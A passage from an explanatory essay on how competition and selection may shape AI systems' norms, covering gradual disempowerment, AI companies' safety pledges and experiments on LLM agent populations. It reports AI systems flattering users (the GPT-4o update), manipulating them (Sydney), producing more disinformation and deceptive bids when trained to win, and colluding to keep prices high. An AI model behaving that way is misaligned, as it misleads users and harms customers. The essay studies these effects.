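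Kulveit and colleagues argue that the allowance would make people depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for taxes, so a later government could cut it and lose little. But rich democracies already spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. Pensioners can vote, many have working relatives, and most younger voters expect to grow old.

People whose labour isn't useful can therefore keep their share as long as they keep political power. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would weaken that power too. A government with automated surveillance might stop a protest before it formed, and its automated police would follow orders that human officers might refuse. Elections could continue while officials relied on AI systems to draft and interpret laws and advise on which to pass.

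Norms have also depended on people to sustain them. Kulveit and colleagues adopt Boyd and Richerson's view that norms which badly harmed their holders tended to disappear when the community failed. AI systems that write, choose and pass on ideas could keep such norms going without a healthy community. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies now behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, and it is a weak example of machine-made culture because people did most of the sharing.

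*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that stories of gradual disempowerment assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. Workers losing their jobs could still vote, and at first they could still strike, so they might stop the process halfway. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would spend some of their growing wealth on influencing laws and public opinion. Tobacco companies did this for decades, though many governments eventually restricted smoking.

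### Traits that could win instead

The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, so the most successful AI agents will probably have undesirable traits, such as pursuing their own interests with little regard for people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and defines a trait as "selfish" if it expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. By that definition, a system that helps engineers build a smarter successor is selfish if the successor is harder for people to understand, even if the system only did what the engineers asked.

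Kulveit and colleagues give more specific reasons to expect certain traits, such as speed, to win. If a manager takes a day to approve a purchase and an AI system takes a minute, the system can make 1,440 decisions in the time the manager makes one. A company that keeps the manager may lose to one that doesn't. The same pressure may discourage companies from consulting people before doing something that affects them, since that also takes time.

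Competition would also favour businesses and ideas that spread easily. Companies can copy an AI system for the price of the computers it runs on, while a human expert takes years to train, so investors have reason to prefer businesses that need few experts. Persuasive ideas would have a similar advantage. Websites already test which version of a page keeps people looking at it, and AI systems could run many more such tests, on political and moral ideas as well as advertisements. The ideas that survived these tests would be the ones that hold attention, whether or not they were true.

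Owners will also tend to choose systems that obey them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI officials, if their makers can control them, would not take bribes, build up power of their own or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Less bribery would be an improvement, but a government that replaced its officials with obedient machines would also lose the officials who disobey out of conscience.

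Selection for obedience works against the selfish AI systems Hendrycks predicts, because a system that expands its own influence at its owner's expense is not obedient. People choose which AI systems to copy, much as they choose which dogs to breed. Selfish traits could still spread where owners fail to notice them, or where they harm someone other than the owner. (The next section covers experiments on which traits do spread.) Obedient systems would also follow bad instructions as well as good ones, so selection for obedience would preserve the values of whoever owned the systems, whether those were liberal or not.

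Obedience is also a problem if AI systems can themselves be harmed. Forethought suggests that developers could design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy servitude that might still be bad. Slaves and colonised peoples won much of their freedom by resisting, but these minds would not want to resist. On Cofnas's explanation, nothing would protect them unless people happened to sympathise with them.

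### Whether trade would still reward honesty

Competition can also favour traits that liberals approve of. A merchant who cheats loses customers, and an AI system that cheats might lose them faster, because its trading partners could keep complete records and share them immediately. Forethought also expects very capable systems to be able to write contracts that nobody can break, which would let groups make deals even if they don't trust each other.

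Such deals could protect values that few people hold. Suppose most people don't care how anyone treats digital minds, but treating them well costs very little. A minority that does care could pay the majority to treat them better, and both groups would be satisfied. Forethought calls this moral trade and thinks it is a more likely route to a very good future than everyone coming to agree about morals.

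However, unbreakable contracts make honest character less valuable. In Bernard Williams's imagined society, people needed to be sincere because nobody could check what they said. Someone who can verify that a partner will keep an agreement doesn't need to know whether the partner is sincere. AI systems might then be perfectly reliable toward anyone who can check on them and still deceive ordinary people, who can't.

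Trade also helps only those who have something to offer. People who own land or shares in AI companies would still have plenty to offer, while people who had relied on their labour for income might have nothing anyone wanted to buy. Honest dealing between traders may not protect anyone else, since even slave traders could be scrupulous about their debts to one another.

Bargaining can reward bad values. In an example from Forethought, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If people with good values are less willing to make threats, they could lose much of what they own to people like Alice. A legal system might ban such threats, but Forethought is not sure that all sides would accept such a system.

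### Copying the winner's strategy

Competition might also have little effect on what people and AI systems ultimately want. In a 2019 post, *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagines that AI systems with unintended aims control 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. He suggests that people might still hope to decide how at least 99% of all resources are eventually used, on average across possible outcomes.

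The argument, which Christiano credits to the researcher Jessica Taylor, depends on symmetry. Dividing the human share among 99 groups gives each 1%, the same share as the AI systems have together. If each group is as good at gaining influence as the AI systems are, none of these 100 equal players can expect to end up with more than another. If the AI systems do well by building power stations or buying land, a human group with its own capable AI can do the same and use the results for its own purposes.

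In the Price equation, the covariance between aims and growth would be zero. Competition would reward good strategies, but each aim would keep roughly its initial share of resources, so initial ownership would matter most. This would be reassuring if people started with 99% of resources, and much less so if a few owners or AI systems started with most of them.

Equal ability is a strong assumption. If the AI systems that reliably do what people want are weaker than the others, the human groups will fall behind. People may also reject a strategy they can't understand well enough to approve, and the alternative they do understand may be slower. Human bodies are a handicap too, because a group that needs clean air can't safely copy a rival that wins by poisoning the air.

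Liberal values face a further difficulty, because they are partly rules about how to behave. Huemer's definition of liberalism includes opposition to gratuitous coercion, so although a liberal group can copy a rival's power stations, it can't copy the rival's robbery of weaker groups and remain liberal. Strategy-stealing therefore protects aims for the distant future, such as wanting a world full of music, better than it protects limits on how a group behaves in the meantime.

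### Exact copies and lasting agreements

Selection depends on differences, and people and cultures always supply them, because children are not copies of their parents and pupils misremember their lessons. But a computer can copy an AI system exactly. If a company runs a million copies of one system, they start with the same values, so selection among them has almost no differences in values to act on.

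Exact copying would first make selection faster, though. If copies of one version increase by 10% a month and copies of its only rival by 5%, the faster version can go from 1% of the total to half in a little over eight years. In the New Guinea estimate, norms took 500 to 1,000 years to spread through competition between groups. Once one version had replaced the others, selection would stop, and so would the drift in norms that worries Hanson, unless somebody changed the system.

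Competing groups could also agree to end selection. If a treaty limited how fast anyone could expand, and every group could verify that the others were complying, no group could spread its values by expanding faster. This matters because evolutionary forces could otherwise determine the future, leaving people's choices with little effect. Forethought calls this a blocker, something that could prevent a very good future even if nearly everyone wanted one. Even people who all held the same moral view might fail to act on it if each feared losing to the rest.

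But a lasting agreement preserves the values of the people who made it. If rulers in 1700 could have fixed their laws forever, they would probably have included slavery. Forethought lists early lock-in as another blocker, because the people who make the most important decisions might prevent later generations from improving on those decisions.

### Patient owners

Selection might also favour people who care about future generations, because they have more reason to save than people who care only about this year. Suppose they hold 1% of the world's wealth and reinvest 90% of their returns, while everyone else reinvests half. If wealth earns 5% a year, their wealth grows by 4.5% a year and everyone else's by 2.5%. After about 240 years, they would own as much as everyone else combined, without having persuaded or coerced anyone. If AI raised returns to 50% a year, this would take about 31 years.

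Forethought considers the patience of altruists a weak reason for hope. A miser who wants the largest possible fortune in a thousand years is just as patient as a philanthropist, and so is a fanatic saving for a future holy war. The important decisions may also come long before patience gives anyone much advantage. Wealth doesn't reliably make people generous either. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at 5%, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

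### A pledge to pause

Competition already affects how cautious AI companies are. In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy that set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make biological weapons, and listed the safeguards each would require. The policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" of more powerful models if safety measures fall behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

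The norm spread at first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, which then influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. These companies copied Anthropic, but not because it had beaten them in the market.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If a careful company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive had told *TIME* that making such commitments alone made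 no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Whether one company's pause makes a catastrophe less likely depends on how much riskier its rivals become in response. Suppose that five companies each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 9.6%. If one company stops, it falls to 7.8%. If that company's customers then move to a rival that hurries to serve them and doubles its own risk to 4%, the total returns to 9.6%. If the rival's risk rises only to 3%, the total is 8.7%, so the pause still reduces the danger. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A pause might also alarm governments into acting, and Williams and Freund count losing that possibility as a real loss from dropping the pledge.

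The new policy says that no such situation had yet arisen. No careless rival had driven Anthropic out of business, but the company changed its promise because it expected keeping it to be too costly. Competition can therefore change a norm long before it eliminates anyone who holds it. This is one reason to expect AI companies' norms to change much faster than those of New Guinea villages.

Competition was not the only reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also blamed tests that could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a political climate hostile to regulation. The old pledge was weaker than it looked, because it already had an escape clause for cases in which a rival reached a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The existing safeguards stayed in place. Williams and Freund add that the pledge gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a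 threshold, since the admission would be expensive. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise the company would not keep. They worry, however, that other companies will cite it as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research. It said that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The farmers in the earlier canal example had the same problem until fines made it worthwhile for everyone to do the repairs.

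*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) listed the obstacles: competition at home and with China, profits, and opposition from President Trump. A company gives up very little by agreeing that everyone should slow down, because the agreement binds nobody until the others act.

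Anthropic did act alone in delaying pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also called for laws that would limit the pace of AI development. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could be a large part of a lead. WPXI also reports an estimate by the research organisation METR that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, a six-week delay now loses roughly as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have then.

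The delay is evidence that competition leaves a leading company some freedom to act on its values, as Britain could afford to give up the slave trade. Its strength as evidence depends on whether the delay was as costly as Anthropic says. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. It also notes that the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, and it accepts that something was postponed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. That might mean investors did not mind the delay, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

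Legislation could do for AI companies what the fines did for the farmers, but only within one country. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one, and resume it slowly if China refused.

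So far the joint measures are voluntary. In September six companies signed an accord with the White House on controlling their own systems. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed in early December to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI systems should surpass human intelligence, hours after Amodei's essay.

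Amodei also thinks competition can spread good practices, and calls this a "Race to the Top". When a researcher joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing toward more powerful AI, which makes others race as well. He thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's own standards are still far too low and a company can set an example without being in the lead.

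The effect also depends on companies needing human researchers. An engineer who cares about safety has influence over an AI company because it wants to hire her, just as a skilled worker once had influence over a state that wanted her taxes. METR's researchers believe that AI caused much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If AI systems take over most of the research, companies will have less reason to care why engineers turn them down.

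## What experiments show about the traits that win among AI systems

Users and developers choose between AI systems, and researchers have begun to study this selection in small simulated populations. Most of the experiments use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

### Do AI systems evolve?

Vallinder and Hughes (2024) argue in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* that language models in use have the variation, inheritance and selection that evolution requires. Models from different companies behave differently, as do copies of one model given different prompts (written instructions that tell a model how to act). Models inherit traits when they learn from text that older models wrote, as with the Sydney character, or when someone copies a prompt that works. Selection happens when users switch to a better assistant or a developer drops a version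 that tests badly.

AI systems can also inherit in ways that animals can't. They could pass on what they have learned and be improved by design without waiting for a lucky mutation, according to the Hungarian research network HUN-REN's description of a 2026 paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. The paper's abstract, reprinted in the Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where nobody does. The philosopher Maarten Boudry titled his reply "Domesticated, not feral". He seems right about the present, since companies still decide which models to train, release and retire, but breeders can also get traits they did not want.

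### Paying for cheap answers

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 work on arithmetic problems such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). The copies differed only in their prompts. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When a copy went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded version of one used by the five most profitable survivors. The copies did not know the payment rules and got no feedback, so they could not plan around the rules.

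In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so a copy had to be right at least 80% of the time to avoid losing money. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other market, wrong answers cost nothing, but copies paid one unit for each token, or fragment of a word, that they wrote. At first they wrote about 309 tokens per sum and lost about 209 units a round. By the end they wrote 160 per sum, and accuracy had fallen from 37% to 10%. The surviving prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

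Copies that wrote out their working were more often right, so selection for short answers also removed the working that made them accurate, even though nobody had rewarded wrong answers. In a third version, the researchers replaced copies at random, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That rise could be chance, but it suggests that rewording alone does not make the prompts worse.

The winning trait was the better one only where the market penalised errors. Real customers would stop paying for answers that were wrong nine times in ten, but many can't check the answers they buy. Pilgrim and colleagues also point out that tokens cost money in most real systems. They tested only one model, on one kind of task. A newer model that could do these sums without writing anything down would probably stay accurate in the cheap market, but the problem could return with harder tasks.

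### The flattering update

A real case of selection by users began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company scores a model's answers during training and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

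OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, and the response again seemed favourable. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because of the favourable results. By Sunday 27 April it had decided the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

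Sycophancy won with users, but it was worse by OpenAI's own standards, and probably by those of many users on reflection. Someone told that his weak business plan is brilliant may press thumbs-up and later lose his savings, but the button records only his first reaction. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This evidence comes from a widely used product rather than a game, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. However, the explanation for the flattery is the company's own early assessment, and outsiders can't check how much the feedback buttons contributed. OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let such problems block a release, which should make a repeat less likely in newer models. But it still regards the buttons as useful, so the pressure toward flattery remains.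 OpenAI also withdrew a version that had won its tests, a correction that market competition may not make.

### Winning customers and votes

El and Zou (2025) studied the same kind of pressure experimentally in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning versions. One method also trained the models to predict the audience's thoughts.

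The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, though not by much. After the second kind of training, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of contests, where 50% would be a tie. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. In one case, the source article said that at least 78 people had died in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. This happened even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons that El and Zou highlight.

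After the simpler training, Qwen's sales pitches became 57% more likely to misrepresent a product, but that was a rise from only about 9 pitches in 1,024 to 15. This version of Qwen won almost no extra sales. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, misleading pitches and populist statements still became more common. Disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average, and posts encouraging harmful behaviour became slightly rarer.

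El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's pitches, and the people preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%). So the gains carried over from simulated customers to real ones. But the grading model found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, up from 2.3% before training. Most of the extra appeal must therefore have come from something other than the falsehoods it could detect, and the experiment doesn't show that the dishonesty increased sales.

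The audience saw only the messages, but real buyers can return a case that turns out not to be silicone, and rivals and regulators can expose false claims. El and Zou expect real users to penalise some fabrications. They also found that OpenAI's service refused to train a model on election material, though it had no comparable rule for sales or social media.

Their models were small, but a later experiment included a much stronger one, GPT-5. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents, models that act on their own to complete a task, bid against each other for contracts and then rewrote their own instructions based on the results. When the rules did not mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and a measure of deception in its bids rose from 0.64 to 0.78. Its bids were already deceptive when it was losing, so deception alone can't explain the improvement.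 But the result gives no reason to expect stronger models to become more honest as they learn to win.

### Cooperation inside a group

Vallinder and Hughes tested whether populations of agents would learn to help one another. Twelve agents, all copies of one model, started with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, every agent met a partner it had never met before. One agent in each pair could give up some of its units, and the other received twice that amount. If nobody gave anything, everyone would finish with 10 units, and if everyone always gave everything, the average would be 30,720. The six richest agents survived, and six new ones wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. This continued for ten generations.

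Selection in this game works against generosity at first, because an agent that gives nothing keeps more than its neighbours. But agents could see how their partner had recently treated others, so they could give less to stingy partners. Cooperation grew in three of five populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its units on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. All five populations of GPT-4o became less generous and slightly poorer, and Gemini 1.5 Flash did little better.

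In the successful Claude populations, the winning trait was also the better one, since everyone became richer. It is less clear that selection was responsible. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, so the model's habits in rewriting advice may have caused part of the increase in generosity. In the Price equation, that part would belong in the second term, which covers change within lineages, rather than the first, which covers selection. Vallinder and Hughes had no population without selection for comparison, though Pilgrim and colleagues later did.

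Letting agents punish each other helped only some models. An agent could give up some of its own units to destroy twice as many of its partner's. Claude's populations became richer with this option, although their agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters. Gemini's agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

### Newer models in larger groups

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, used newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model to write strategies for three games, with instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited, and turned the strategies into computer code. They then simulated 512 users, who each chose a model and one of these two attitudes. Users compared results and tended to copy those who had done better.

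In one game, each player has one unit to keep or contribute, and contributions are doubled and shared equally. Contributors get back half of their own unit in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying. Efficiency runs from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best.

| Game | Group size | Public-spirited users | Efficiency |
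|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pot | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Contributing to a shared pot | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster if enough players pay | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Preventing a disaster if enough players pay | 64 | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 64 | 19% | 15% |

In the larger groups, the selfish attitude won and nearly everyone did badly. Willis and colleagues think small groups did better partly because some of them contained only public-spirited players, and these groups earned more. If half of all users are public-spirited, about one in 16 random groups of 4 will contain only public-spirited players, while practically no random group of 64 will.

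The earlier formula for costly norms shows that this is not the whole explanation. When groups of 4 form at random, a quarter of the variation in attitudes lies between groups, so to spread, a costly habit must benefit the group more than three times as much as it costs the individual. In the shared-pot game the benefit only equals the cost, so players who always contributed would become less common even in small groups. But many of the public-spirited strategies contributed only if enough others had done so in the previous round, which limited what selfish players could take from them.

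The result suggests that cooperation among newer models is still fragile, though the models tested were small, cheap versions run at low effort to save money. The result also depends on how strongly users follow success, but larger groups had a greater risk of bad outcomes at every setting. Unlike the simulated users, real users have reasons to stay with a product, and real agents could talk, build reputations or sign contracts. The closest real parallel in the paper is the programs that gather training data for AI companies, which have overwhelmed some small code-hosting sites by downloading too much at once.

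### Which kind of competition?

Some evidence suggests that competition between groups favours cooperation among AI agents too. According to *The Energy Society* (2026), Tonini and Galke found that repeated encounters and rivalry between groups were essential for keeping language-model agents cooperative. Other results it describes are mixed. Ma and colleagues found that the threat of elimination made debating agents more combative and worse at the task, while Dai and colleagues found that scarce resources led agents in a simulated society to cooperate more.

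Some of the difference may come from what the agents compete for. In the simulation from *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9% to 14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive. When all of them survived but only some could reproduce, attacks disappeared. The agents had no instructions about how to behave, so this change came from the situation and from whatever the model had learned in training. A model trained on a lot of text about courtship may be imitating it, which would make this weak evidence about competition between companies.

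Cooperation can harm outsiders. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) simulated markets with two sellers, both run by language models. Another model repeatedly improved the advice that the sellers shared. The sellers learned to keep prices high without any explicit agreement, even in new markets. They gained at their customers' expense, much as the Turkana gain by cooperating on raids that harm their neighbours. In real markets, new sellers can enter and the law can punish collusion, but a similar arrangement could arise if rival shops come to rely on the same pricing software.

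### Norms that win without being better

Some norms spread in AI populations although they have no advantage. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 agents play a game in which randomly paired agents each picked a letter. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five encounters and did not know it belonged to a population. The whole population still settled on one letter, usually within about 15 rounds.

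Some letters won much more often than others, although none was better. When only Q and M were available, a single Llama 3.1 agent picked them about equally at first. But agents that had played M, failed, switched to Q and failed again went back to M 85% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45% of the time. This asymmetry grew as agents interacted, so testing them one at a time would not have revealed which letter the population would choose.

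Ashery and colleagues also showed that agents that always played the other letter could overturn a settled convention. The share of the population needed to convert the rest was 2% in one case and 67% in another, depending on the model and on which letter it already favoured. If real norms among AI agents worked this way, a company that controlled a small share of the agents could sometimes choose the norm for everyone. But agents lose nothing by agreeing on a letter. A norm of fair dealing may be harder to spread or to overturn, because some agents would gain by breaking it.

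Critics have argued that such results can't be distinguished from data leakage, meaning that the models may be reproducing similar human experiments from their training data. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that more work is needed. Leakage could explain why the agents settle on a shared letter, but it less easily explains why they prefer M to Q. The size of the minority needed to change a convention varied so much among the study's four models, all from 2024 or earlier, that it gives little basis for predicting what newer models would do.
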